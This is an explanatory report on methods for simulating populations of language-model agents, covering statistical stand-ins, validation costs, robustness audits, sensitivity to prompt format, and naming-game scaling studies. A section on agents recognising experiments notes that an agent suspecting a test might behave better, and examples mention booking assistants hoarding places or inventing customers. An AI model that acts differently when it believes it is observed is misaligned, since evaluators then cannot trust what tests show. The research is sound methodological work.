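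Willis and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified a great deal. Players had only two actions, couldn't communicate, and couldn't revise their strategies during a game, although a strategy could respond to what others did. Users cared only about payoffs and could switch models freely. The researchers therefore treat the results as signs of risk and of differences between models, not as forecasts. They also don't compare the programs with the same models choosing round by round. An agent that could choose each round might abandon a bad rule when it noticed the forest disappearing, so the results apply most directly to assistants that run on rules prepared in advance.

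### Fitting a formula to recorded decisions

If experimenters already have records of agents' decisions, they can fit a statistical formula to them. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) tests how well this works for agents that repeatedly agree or disagree with a statement after hearing from their neighbours. The formula gives the probability that an agent will agree in the next round:

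p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + …))).

The z's are inputs, such as the agent's current opinion, and the θ's are weights that set how much each input matters. The baseline b sets the probability when all the inputs are zero. For example, suppose the only input is the current opinion, which is 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. With b = 0 and a weight of 2, an agent that agrees now has an 88% chance of agreeing next time, and one that disagrees has a 12% chance. The formula leaves out anything that isn't an input, such as how persuasive a neighbour's message was.

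Itkin used 9,455 recorded trajectories from *Physics of Agents*, a study by El and colleagues. Each trajectory follows 32 agents through eight opinion updates, and all the agents in a population run on the same model, one of four small or older ones. Some versions of the formula used only an agent's own opinions and the round number. Others added the population's average opinion, the neighbours' opinions or opinions from earlier rounds. Itkin tested all the versions on 18 questions not used in the fitting.

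Each version went through two tests. In the first, it received the real history and predicted each agent's next opinion. In the second, it received only the starting opinions and generated every later round itself, as a stand-in would in a large simulation.

Knowing the neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individuals in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test setting. On new questions, it also improved forecasts of the group's average opinion. When the test used both new questions and new networks, predictions of individuals still clearly improved, but the gain in the group forecasts was so small that it could have been due to chance. Adding opinions from earlier rounds slightly improved predictions of individuals but did not clearly improve the group forecasts.

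In one combination, Llama agents answering subjective questions on new networks, better predictions of individuals went with worse forecasts of the group:

| What the formula used | Error for individuals | Error for the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions and the round | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| Also the population's average | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| Also the neighbours' number and opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

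The individual error is log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions and would be 0.69 for a formula that always predicted 50%. The group error is measured on the average opinion, which runs from −1 to 1, so 0.531 means the predicted share of agents in agreement was off by about 27 percentage points. Itkin chose this case afterwards because it shows the reversal clearly. Adding the neighbours' opinions lowered the estimated group error in 14 of the 16 combinations.

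### Why small individual errors can add up

A stand-in's errors about individual agents can cancel out or add up across the group. If a stand-in overstates the chance of agreement by 10 percentage points for half the agents and understates it by 10 for the other half, its forecast of the group's next average is still correct. A stand-in that overstates every agent's chance by 3 points is more accurate about each individual, but its forecast for the group is 3 points too high. In the following round, its agents react to neighbours who agree too often, which can push the forecast further from the truth.

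Itkin uses standard results from probability theory to limit how far the group forecast can go wrong. Let P be the true probabilities of all the possible histories of the population, and Q the stand-in's probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), measures how badly Q approximates P, and is zero when they are the same. If the stand-in starts from the same state as the real population and draws each agent's next opinion independently, then

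D(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[Cₜ + Σᵢ Dᵢₜ].

Dᵢₜ is the divergence between the true and predicted probabilities for agent i in round t. Cₜ measures how much the agents' next opinions depend on one another once we know the recorded history. E averages over the histories that the real population could produce. The formula adds up the errors for every agent and round, and the correlations that the stand-in misses.

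The correlation term matters because a stand-in can predict each agent's probabilities correctly and still get the group's behavior wrong. Suppose 16 agents all choose server A in half of the runs and all choose server B in the other half. A stand-in that gives each agent a 50% chance of choosing A matches every individual probability, but in most runs it sends roughly half the agents to each server, so it misses the overload. A stand-in could similarly miss correlations between agents' opinions if many agents read the same persuasive message and the records contain only their opinions. Itkin didn't measure how much of the error came from such correlations.

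For any group outcome O, such as the final share of agents that agree, the error in the stand-in's average forecast is limited by

|E_P[O] − E_Q[O]| ≤ R √(D(P‖Q)/2),

where R is the difference between the largest and smallest possible values of O. If the total divergence is zero, the forecast is exactly right. But small errors soon make the limit useless. Predicting a 57% chance when the truth is 50% gives a divergence of about 0.01. With 64 agents, six rounds and no missed correlations, errors of that size add up to 3.84, and the formula says only that the forecast share is off by at most 139 percentage points. To guarantee an error of at most 10 points, the stand-in would have to be within about half a percentage point for every decision.

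The limit also gets looser as the population grows, because there are more individual errors to add. The actual error may be much smaller than the limit, or may rise while the limit falls, so an experimenter has to run the stand-in and measure its group error directly.

### An effect that new statements did not confirm

In an earlier test on about 20 statements, Itkin had the formula use opinions from two previous rounds as well as the current one. This made group forecasts worse for agents running on Gemma, a small Google model, and better for those on Qwen, an Alibaba model. A reader could easily have concluded that the two models use past opinions differently.

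Itkin then fixed the formulas, the comparisons and the scoring before collecting 192 new runs on 24 more statements. In forecasts from the starting opinions, the effect of adding past opinions was too uncertain to distinguish from zero for either model. For Gemma, even the direction of the effect differed between two error measures. The effect may still exist, but the new data give little reason to build an explanation on it.

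Past opinions did help with Qwen when the formula was first given data from three real rounds, reducing the mean squared error of the group forecast by about 12%. But a much simpler model had a mean squared error of 0.014, compared with 0.144 for a version of the neighbour formula adjusted to the same three rounds. The simpler model used only two numbers, the chance that an agent will agree in the next round if it agrees now and the chance that it will if it disagrees now.

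### How to validate a stand-in

Validation starts before the stand-in is fitted, when experimenters choose which group outcome to check and how much error to tolerate. The booking platform's operator plans to restrict the upgrade if it lowers ordinary owners' success rate by 3 percentage points. A stand-in that could misestimate this effect by 3 points is no use for that decision, so the operator might set the tolerance at 2 points.

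The operator then runs the full model at affordable population sizes. At $1.80 per assistant per run, running both conditions 30 times at each of three sizes (25, 50 and 100 assistants) costs $18,900. Some of these runs must cover situations that the operator did not use to build the stand-in. If the operator fitted a formula to courses with plenty of places, for instance, the test should include courses with very few. The fitting data also need enough variety. In one of Itkin's experiments, all the training responses were identical for 9 of the 23 pairs of model and question, so they contained no information about how agents influence one another.

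In the test, the stand-in has to generate the whole run from the same starting conditions as the full model, because correcting it with real decisions along the way would hide errors that build up. The operator should compare the two on the average success rate, the spread of results between runs, and the effect of the upgrade, because a stand-in can match the average while missing rare collapses.

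A small test can miss a large error, so a non-significant difference between the stand-in and the full model doesn't show that the stand-in is accurate enough. Suppose success rates in the full-model runs have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 30 runs per condition, the margin of error on the upgrade's effect is about 1 point. If the stand-in's estimate differs from the full model's by half a point, the true discrepancy is probably between −0.5 and 1.5 points, within the tolerance of 2. If the estimates differ by 1.5 points, the discrepancy could be as large as 2.5, so the operator needs more runs or a better stand-in.

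The stand-in should also beat a trivial baseline, such as assuming that nothing changes after the first round. In Itkin's reanalysis of the public data, the formula that included neighbours' opinions beat that baseline in only 11 of 16 combinations.

If the stand-in passes at every size, the operator can check whether its error grows with the population. Replacing only some of the agents gives further evidence. Itkin describes Light Society, a system that replaces language-model decisions with small neural networks. Its developers tested a network of 10,000 agents, varying the share replaced from 0% to 100%. If results change sharply above a certain share, the real agents may have been correcting the stand-ins' mistakes.

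Large populations can also reach situations that never arose in the small ones. To check for this, the operator can give the full model 1,000 situations from a large simulated run, for about $9, and compare its answers with the stand-in's. If they differ, the operator can add those situations to the fitting data and repeat the validation on others.

One full-model run with 10,000 assistants would cost $18,000. If its outcome lay far outside the range of a thousand stand-in runs, the operator should reject the stand-in at that size. An outcome inside the range would be much weaker evidence for the stand-in, because a single run can land there even when the stand-in gets the average wrong.

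## Checking that a result is not produced by the set-up

A stand-in can match the full model at every population size and still mislead, because the experiment may have produced the behaviour in both. Suppose the booking platform's operator finds that assistants hoard swimming places. If their instructions were to "secure as many places as possible", the finding mostly shows that the model follows instructions. If the scenario resembles a well-known puzzle about shared resources, the model may have reproduced the outcome described in its training data.

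Experimenters can look for such problems with robustness checks, which repeat an experiment after changing a detail that shouldn't matter. If a result disappears when someone renames the servers or turns a paragraph into a list, it's a poor guide to how deployed agents will behave.

### An audit of 576 studies

In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited 576 studies that used groups of language models to simulate social behaviour. The studies came from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR stands for six criteria, which the researchers based on mistakes they had found in an earlier sample of 39 papers.

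| Criterion | What the audit required | Studies that met it | What to ask when agents are the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds, personalities or roles | 85.4% | Do the agents differ as much as deployed ones do? |
| Interaction | One agent's output affects another agent | 92.6% | The same, if the claim is about a population |
| Memory | Agents act more than once and retain something | 83.5% | Does their memory work like that of deployed agents? |
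| Minimal control | Fewer than three of six models say the prompts steer agents towards the result | 46.7% | Would real owners and developers write these instructions? |
| Unawareness | Fewer than three of six models can identify the experiment | 37.7% | Do agents act as they would outside a test? |
| Realism | The study compares its results with human data | 36.1% | Does anyone compare the results with deployed agents? |

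Only 14 studies (2.4%) met all six criteria, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one. The others reported too little to tell whether they met all six. The first three criteria were fairly easy to meet. For example, a study met the profile criterion if it gave its agents a role or a personality, whether or not the agents then behaved differently.

Zhou and colleagues intend the criteria for claims about people and say they don't apply to studies of how a group of machines behaves, so the last column is an adaptation. The profile criterion changes the most. People differ, so a simulation that represents them with identical agents is flawed. But a platform may face thousands of nearly identical assistants, and giving each one an invented personal history would make the test worse. The interaction and unawareness criteria apply almost unchanged.

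### Instructions that dictate the outcome

To measure steering, Zhou and colleagues showed six recent models each study's prompts and its goal, and asked whether the prompts pushed agents towards the desired result. On average, the models flagged 50.6% of the prompts. This figure is rough because Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27% and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72%. On a sample of 33 studies, the models agreed only moderately with human reviewers, partly because the models often wrongly flagged personality descriptions as steering.

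The researchers also re-ran five published experiments, including a simulation of fake news from *From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2024), by Yuhan Liu and colleagues. In the re-run, two of 30 agents started out believing a false story. In each of 20 rounds, agents talked to three others, reflected, and decided whether to believe it. The original prompt told them to show confirmation bias by favouring information that fitted their existing beliefs. With that instruction, 56% of agents believed the story at the end, compared with 33% without it.

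Any edit to the prompt might have had a similar effect, so the researchers reworded both versions without changing their meaning. A gap of 16 percentage points remained, down from 23, so the instruction produced a good part of the belief that the original study had treated as emergent. The abstract's claim that such findings often "vanish or reverse" is too strong here, since a third of the agents still believed the story. The re-run also used GPT-3.5, a very old model.

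Another re-run repeated a telephone game in which 15 agents passed a message along a chain. The original prompt asked them to be as accurate as possible. When the researchers removed that request, the message's meaning drifted faster, so some of the reported accuracy came from the prompt.

When the agents themselves are the subject, an experiment should sometimes keep instructions that encourage the result. If owners will tell their booking assistants to get a place no matter what, the experiment should include that instruction. The operator can also run a version without it to measure how much of the hoarding comes from what owners write. This helps in choosing a remedy, because a platform might be able to change its default instructions more easily than the model.

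### Agents that recognise the experiment

The training data of language models includes descriptions of the classic experiments in social science. In the audit's recognition test, six models were given a study's instructions, then asked to forget them, infer what the user was studying, and name the social phenomenon. They were right in 65.2% of cases overall, about 84% for strategic games such as public goods games, and only 25% for open-ended societies of agents. Abstract games, which are inexpensive to repeat, are therefore also the easiest to recognise.

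The test probably overstates how often agents recognise an experiment while taking part, because asking whether the instructions replicate a social experiment strongly suggests that they do. An assistant that is booking a swimming course may never consider whether it is in an experiment. But an agent can suspect that it is being tested without being able to name the theory, and that suspicion might be enough to make it behave better.

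For deployed agents, a more useful check would be to ask the agents in the experiment at random moments to describe their situation, then ask agents doing real work the same question. If 40% of the experimental agents and 5% of the real ones mention a test, the experiment has a problem. The comparison is necessary because agents can also mistake real work for a test, as some did in the AI Village.

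#### Friends, enemies and a famous theory

Recognition may explain a result in *Large Language Models Can Achieve Social Balance* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024). Balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946, concerns friendships and hostilities among three people. A group is balanced if all three are friends or if two friends share an enemy. A later version of the theory also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. If Ann likes both Bob and Carl, but Bob and Carl hate each other, the group is unbalanced, and the theory predicts that somebody will change sides.

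In the original set-up, each agent saw all the relationships and chose whether to like or dislike the others. When Zhou and colleagues repeated this with Llama 3 70B, 61% of 640 runs ended in balance. The share fell to 34% when they gave the agents personalities and made them infer the relationships from conversation. Agents that befriended two agents who disliked each other usually remarked on the awkwardness and kept both friends.

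Even so, some balance remained. Each of the three agents has a feeling about each of the other two, which makes six feelings and 2⁶ = 64 combinations. If balance requires both members of a pair to feel the same way about each other, only 5 of the 64 are balanced, so random feelings would produce balance about 8% of the time.

The cause of the drop is also unclear. When the researchers tried the changes separately, conversation made little difference, while giving the agents personalities lowered balance by 14 percentage points and hiding the relationships lowered it by 26. But hiding the relationships removes information as well as clues to the theory, and an agent can't take sides in a feud it hasn't noticed. A cleaner test would show agents all the relationships but disguise them, for example as three firms deciding whose deliveries to accept. If balance still fell, recognition of the theory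 would be a more convincing explanation.

The original transcripts offer some support for it, since agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. Researchers similarly disagree about whether results from the naming game reflect training data.

### Agreement without influence

Identical agents can agree without influencing one another. If ten copies of a model each approve a proposal 90% of the time when they review it alone, all ten will approve it in about 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰) without communicating. An experimenter who lets them talk and sees unanimous approval in 40% of runs might report that consensus emerged, although conversation added at most about 5 percentage points.

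Agents that start out different can also become alike because they drift towards the model's usual way of responding. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, propose an index of this loss of variety:

DHI(t) = 1 − Var(Xₜ) / Var(X₀).

Here Var(X₀) is the variance of the agents' opinions at the start and Var(Xₜ) is their variance at step t. If the variance falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. A high index can result from either persuasion or drift, so the experimenter should also calculate it for agents that work alone. If it reaches 0.7 for them as well, conversation explains little of the convergence. The solitary writers in Zheng and colleagues' budget experiment served a similar purpose.

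Taillandier and colleagues also suggest replacing the agents with ones that don't interact but make each choice as often overall as the originals did. If the population's behaviour stays the same, within a margin fixed in advance, the choice frequencies explain it without interaction. The experimenter has to compare more than averages, because the replacement agents are designed to match those. For example, if 100 independent agents each choose A half the time, between 40 and 60 of them will choose it in most runs. If runs with the original agents end with about 5 or about 95 choosing A, the agents are probably influencing one another, or reacting to something that differs between runs.

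#### Summaries in place of interaction

Some studies never let agents interact. In *Herd Behavior* (2025), Cho, Guntuku and Ungar told a single agent how many others had chosen each answer to a question and checked whether it switched. When Zhou and colleagues replaced these counts with a conversation between agents, GPT-4o-mini's odds of switching to the others' answer were lower by a factor of about 1.5.

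An experiment can give assistants a summary of demand if they would also see one in the target deployment, such as a booking platform that displays "200 assistants want this place". If assistants would learn about demand only by messaging one another, the experiment has to include those messages.

One finding still held after this change. In an earlier study by De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), agents joined a network one at a time and chose friends after seeing how many friends everyone had, and a few agents became extremely popular. In the re-run, newcomers instead chatted with every existing member and chose friends based on their impressions. A few agents still became extremely popular, and the slopes of the two distributions of friend counts were statistically indistinguishable. With five runs of 300 agents, this test could have missed a moderate difference.

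Researchers like summaries because the number of conversations grows quickly with the population. A network of 300 agents needs 300 decisions with summaries but 44,850 conversations without them, one for each pair. The original study's 2,500 agents would need about 3.1 million conversations. An experimenter could compare both versions in a small population, then use summaries in a large one if the results match.

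### One persona in three formats

A change that isn't meant to steer the agents can affect the result even more than a biased instruction. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents choose each round whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that agent gets nothing and the other gets 5.

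The researchers gave every agent a persona that told it to be strategic and maximise its payoff. They wrote the persona as plain prose, a descriptive bullet list, or a table, and ran each version 30 times. When both agents ran on GPT-5.2, switching from prose to bullets lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points. With DeepSeek V3.2, the same switch changed cooperation by about 1 point.

In the group's follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2's cooperation was 98.2% with prose, 23.0% with bullets and about 97% with a table. Format also had some effect on DeepSeek, whose cooperation differed by 7.7 points between prose and the table.

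The follow-up also compares agents that played against copies of themselves with agents that played against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates. The table shows how much cooperation changed, in percentage points, when the persona changed from prose to bullet points.

| Model | Playing simple programs (average) | Playing a copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 |
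| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 1 |

For three of the models, format mattered much more when agents played each other than when they played the programs. Retaliation is a plausible explanation, because one agent's defection gives its partner a reason to defect too. But interaction can also hide the effect of format. Changing GPT-5.2's persona from prose to a table shifted its cooperation by an average of 59 percentage points against the programs but only 1 against a copy of itself. Against the program that always cooperates, agents with the table earned 2 points more per round than agents with prose. The only possible payoffs there are 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so the agents with prose must always have cooperated and those with the table must always have defected. A robustness check on single agents therefore can't show that a population is robust.

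When AI agents are the subject, this sensitivity is also a finding. Real owners will write instructions as paragraphs, lists and tables, so the experimenter should mix those formats within one population, in roughly the proportions expected in deployment. Averaging results from single-format populations wouldn't be enough, because agents with differently formatted instructions will meet and may provoke one another.

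### Matching the checks to the claim

Ye and colleagues divide the choices an audit should vary into three levels. The agent level covers the model, persona and memory. The interaction level covers who acts, when, and what they can see or do. The system level covers the network, the institutions and the population's size and make-up. An audit can change the design itself, for example by giving agents longer memories, or change only how it is presented, such as by showing the same memories as a list.

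Nobody can test every combination, so the researchers tie the amount of checking to the strength of the claim:

- An exploratory probe suggests a possibility, such as "assistants may invent customers". It needs modest evidence that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model.
- A mechanism claim says why something happens, such as "assistants invent customers because places are scarce". It needs checks on the agents, their memory, how they interact, the environment and the measurements.
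- A policy claim says what an intervention would do, such as "verifying accounts will stop them". It needs the strongest evidence, because someone may act on it.

#### An echo chamber that depends on its network

The researchers apply the scheme to a simulated social network of 100 agents that discuss the regulation of AI for 15 rounds. Each agent has a fixed opinion and sees recent posts only from its neighbours. They measure the share of replies and reposts that stay within one side of the debate.

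With GPT-5.2, that share was 46% when the starting network only slightly favoured connections between like-minded agents, and 54% in both networks that favoured them more strongly. Ye and colleagues conclude that the echo-chamber claim holds only for some networks. Their 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, though. A second measure, which accounts for how active each group is, shows that agents favoured their own side more than chance would predict even in the first network.

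Giving the most connected positions to different groups changed the same-side share from 69% to 76%, so it affected how strong the echo chamber was but not whether one formed. The researchers treat both network features as part of the social situation, so a result that depends on them needs a narrower claim, whereas a cooperation rate that depends on bullet points is an implementation problem.

The follow-up gives a good reason to check all three levels. Rewriting GPT-5.2's personas from bullets to prose left 99.7% of agents' choices between posting, reposting, replying and staying silent unchanged. But agents often picked different people to answer, and the network became clearly less divided, changes that a check of action types alone would have missed.

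### When the model changes under the same name

If a model is updated partway through an experiment but keeps its name, the update is hard to notice, and two runs with identical code may give different results.

The two papers by Ye and colleagues show how hard such discrepancies are to explain. In the first, doubling the number of posts each GPT-5.2 agent saw raised the same-side share from 54.2% to 56.8%, while making agents active more often had no clear effect. In the follow-up, more posts had no clear effect, while more frequent activity shifted the share by 3.2 percentage points. Both papers compare the same two settings of each feature, with 30 runs per setting. The follow-up uses different statistical tests, but that can't explain why the estimated effect of extra posts fell from 2.6 points to 0.6. The cause could be chance or a change in the code, the networks or the model.

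Experimenters can make this easier to resolve by requesting a dated version of the model, or by storing their own copy if its developer allows downloads. They can also keep 50 fixed situations and ask the model about each one 20 times before the experiment and 20 times after. These 2,000 calls cost $18 at 0.9 cents each. If the answers shift, the model has probably changed. Comparisons between conditions may still hold even if absolute levels differ between versions.

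### How far the defence goes

The audit doesn't contradict the title of the 2025 position paper by Anthis, Liu and colleagues, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, because most of the failures found in the audit come from choices that researchers can change. But a promising method can still produce unreliable results.

Taillandier and colleagues defend such simulations more specifically, and only for some uses. They consider them highly valuable for games and training exercises, where the story matters more than accuracy. They also accept exploratory research if its patterns persist with new random seeds, paraphrased prompts and a second model, and if data could prove it wrong. For studies that explain causes, they want language models to have only limited roles inside simulations with explicit rules. They consider precise forecasts unsupported.

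Ye and colleagues answer several objections to their demands. One is that every empirical method is sensitive to researchers' choices. They agree, but reply that other fields have standard ways of handling this. Another is that language models aren't people, so even a robust simulation can only suggest hypotheses. They accept that such a simulation would still be weaker evidence than a study of people. This objection has much less force when the study is about the AI agents themselves.

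The remaining objection is cost. At $1.80 per assistant per run, each repeat of a two-condition comparison with 50 assistants and 30 runs per condition costs $5,400, so four repeats would cost $21,600. That is too much to spend on a passing idea, but reasonable before a platform changes its rules for thousands of customers.

### A checklist

Before starting, the experimenter should decide how large a change in the result counts as a failure, as when validating a stand-in. For the booking platform, the limit might again be a change of 2 percentage points in the upgrade's effect on ordinary owners.

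1. Recognition test. Ask agents at several points to describe their situation, and search their reasoning for mentions of a test. If they suspect one more often than deployed agents do, disguise the experiment with a new story and the same payoffs. If behaviour then changes under several different disguises, the original result probably applies only to agents that recognise the test.

2. Neutral rewording. Remove any sentence that encourages the expected behaviour, unless real owners would write it. Then try several paraphrases and formats. If only the removal matters, report the result as an effect of that instruction. If harmless paraphrases also change the result, limit the claim to the wordings tested, or sample the wordings that owners actually use.

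3. Changed order and labels. Swap the order of options and turns, and rename the agents and choices. In the original network study, De Marzo and colleagues had to shuffle names because the model preferred some of them. If agents follow a name or position, randomise it in every run and estimate the effect again. If the effect disappears, the label or position had produced it.

4. Second model. If the result fails on another model, limit the claim to deployments that use the first one. Passing on one extra model is weak evidence of generality. Someone who had checked the bullet-point persona only on DeepSeek would have missed the huge effect in GPT-5.2.

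5. Removed interaction. Give isolated agents the same information and combine their choices. If the population result remains, don't attribute it to persuasion, norms or consensus. It may still be harmful, since the 16 agents in the server experiment overloaded server A on their first move without any influence from one another.

6. Repeat on a later date. Use the same code, settings and model name, and ask the fixed situations again. If both the result and those answers have changed, the model has probably changed, so attach a date and version to the original claim. If only the result has changed, look for differences in the code or environment and do more runs, because the first result may have been luck.

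## How outcomes change as the population grows

A result may hold at only one population size, even if it still holds after rewording, with a second model and at a later date. The booking platform's operator can afford to test 50 or 100 assistants, but the real platform may have 10,000. A size sweep repeats the experiment at several population sizes, with everything else held fixed, to show whether the outcome depends on size. The most thorough sweep so far used a very simple game.

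### The naming game

The naming game models how a group comes to share an arbitrary convention, such as a word for a new object. Agents are paired at random, and each chooses a word without seeing its partner's choice. They remember only their last five encounters. These rules were the same when response tables replaced the agents. Agents gain points for matching their current partner and lose points for failing to, but they get no reward for agreement across the group.

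In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran this game with populations of 24 agents and a list of ten letters. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, one model per population. Every population settled on a single letter, and with all but the oldest model this took about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter, at a similar speed per agent.

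#### A preference that no agent starts with

Some letters won far more often than others, though each should win equally often if all were equally attractive. This happened even with models whose first choices showed no significant preference. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and examined what Llama 3.1 did after each possible history.

In 10,000 tries with an empty memory, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. After one encounter, they almost always repeated a letter that had matched and switched from one that hadn't, whether it was M or Q. A preference for M appeared in the third encounter. Agents that had failed with M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, while agents that had failed with Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents chose M 56% of the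 time, so they then met M more often, which gave them more reason to use it.

A developer who asked each agent for its favourite letter would have found no preference, because the preference depends on memories that agents acquire only by interacting. But the developer could find it without running a population by testing the model with all the possible memories.

#### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it takes to overturn a settled convention. They started populations in full agreement on one letter, then added committed agents that always used the other. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. Llama 3.1 populations that started on their weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

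The two extremes come from different set-ups. The 2% figure is one agent in a population of 48 where agents remembered three encounters, while the 67% figure is 16 agents in a population of 24 where they remembered five. The experiment also can't show whether the number of committed agents needed grows with the population. On a platform with 10,000 assistants, an attack might take 200 committed agents (2%) or just one.

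### Could the agents have read about the game?

The naming game appears in published research, so descriptions of it may be in the language models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the reported behaviour is "observationally equivalent to data leakage", meaning it would look the same if the models were reproducing that data.

Ashery and colleagues had anticipated part of this by replacing the letters with random six-character strings and rewriting the rules as bullet points and as a narrative. Populations still agreed and favoured one string over the other. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), they accept that contamination is an important problem for this kind of research but maintain that it doesn't explain their main results.

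The results with random strings are good evidence about which convention wins, because the models could not have learned the winner from their training data. They are weaker evidence about why populations agree at all. A model might have learned from descriptions of such games that players repeat what works and otherwise copy their partner, and it could apply that rule to any labels. An experimenter could test this by disguising the game, for example as two firms choosing a file format for their invoices. If agents still converged, they would probably converge in deployment too, regardless of where they learned the rule.

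### From two agents to a million

In a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, Flint and colleagues replaced live model calls with tables of each model's choice probabilities, which made it practical to run the game 1,000 times at each population size. Quadir said in a press release from City St George's, University of London, that the populations ranged from two agents to a million.

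The researchers tested eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", with four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B. They compared an agent's preference before any encounters with the share of runs in which the population settled on each word. They found three kinds of difference:

- Interaction can amplify a preference. Llama and GPT agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" at the start, and their populations settled on "Mexican" more often than that lean alone would suggest.
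- It can create one. GPT agents started out neutral between "White" and "African", but as populations grew through four sizes, the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100%.
- It can reverse one. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

For the last pair, a test with two or four agents would have pointed to the wrong word. This was one of the pairs Flint and colleagues checked with direct calls to the model, so the reversal is unlikely to be an artefact of the tables.

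Across the word pairs and models, larger populations were more predictable. Above some threshold size, every run that reached agreement settled on the same word, which the researchers call the strong word. The threshold was only two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White", so no single population size is large enough for every experiment. The winning word also depended on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

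The agents didn't always reach agreement. Large Llama populations often failed to settle on either "old" or "young", or on either "less" or "more", and small Qwen populations failed to settle on either "husband" or "wife" in a few runs.

These results provide little evidence about how today's agents would treat real people. The agents chose between words that had no meaning in the game, and "bias" here means only a preference for one of two equally good options. All four models are now old, and each population ran on a single model. In a mixed population, one model's strong word could be another's weak word, and the researchers haven't tested which word would prevail.

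### Predicting an infinitely large population

Flint and colleagues explain the certainty of large populations with a mean-field prediction, which is a calculation of how an infinitely large, well-mixed population would behave. It tracks the share of agents with each possible memory:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and dx_k/dt is how fast that share changes. In one unit of time, t, the average agent has one encounter. The sums run over every possible state i of an agent and j of its partner. Because pairs form at random, x_i x_j is the chance that an agent in state i meets one in state j. P_k(i, j) is the chance that this encounter leaves the first agent in state k. The term −x_k removes the agents that were in state k before their encounters, and the sums add all agents that are in it afterwards, including those that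 stayed.

The real game has 1,365 states, but two are enough to show how the equation works. Suppose each agent remembers only which word, A or B, it will use next, and x is the share that will use A. Agents that match keep their word. When an A-agent meets a B-agent, the A-agent keeps its word with probability 0.6, and the B-agent switches to A with probability 0.5. So P_A(A, A) = 1, P_A(A, B) = 0.6, P_A(B, A) = 0.5 and P_A(B, B) = 0. The equation becomes

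dx/dt = −x + x² + 0.6x(1 − x) + 0.5(1 − x)x = 0.1x(1 − x).

The share stops changing only when x is 0 or 1, where the right-hand side is zero. At every value in between, the right-hand side is positive, so A spreads. A population that all uses B is therefore unstable, because A takes over once a few agents switch to it. Universal use of A is stable, since the population returns to it if a few agents switch to B. Starting from an even split, A reaches 99% after about 46 encounters per agent.

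#### Why chance decides small populations

In a finite population, luck can overcome the slight advantage of A. Suppose the two agents in each encounter decide independently. When an A-agent meets a B-agent, A gains a user with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and loses one with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Otherwise, the totals stay the same. The number of A-agents therefore follows a random walk that ends when it reaches 0 or N. From an even split, the chance that everyone ends up with A is

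1 / (1 + (0.20/0.30)^(N/2)).

The table compares this with a weaker advantage, where A-agents keep their word with probability 0.52 instead of 0.6.

| Population size | Runs ending in all A, stronger advantage | Runs ending in all A, weaker advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 52% |
| 10 | 88% | 60% |
| 20 | 98% | 69% |
| 100 | Over 99.99% | 98% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

A single lucky encounter decides the outcome in a population of two, but in a population of 1,000, B would need hundreds more lucky encounters than A, and A has the advantage in every encounter. The mean-field equation predicts all A in every row, so it predicts the outcome well above about 20 agents with the stronger advantage and above about 100 with the weaker one. Differences in the strength of such advantages could help explain why the thresholds in the real game range from two agents to 10,000.

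#### When history matters

With only two states, this equation can have at most one stable outcome, but longer memories allow more. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", Flint and colleagues calculate that agreement on either word would be stable in an infinite population. A population that starts with empty memories settles on "African", but one that began in agreement on "White" would keep using that word unless something disturbed it enough.

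For Llama with "straight" and "gay", by contrast, agreement on "straight" is unstable, so a large population would drift away from it. With "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, which explains why large Llama populations didn't settle. An experimenter who wants to predict a deployment whose agents already have habits should therefore start some runs with those habits. Runs that start only from empty memories could give clear results without showing whether existing habits would last.

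### When larger groups stop agreeing

Growth can also prevent agreement. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of everyone else's current opinions and chose again. The agents had no memory and got no reward for agreeing. The researchers also kept swapping the two labels at random, which removed any preference for one of them.

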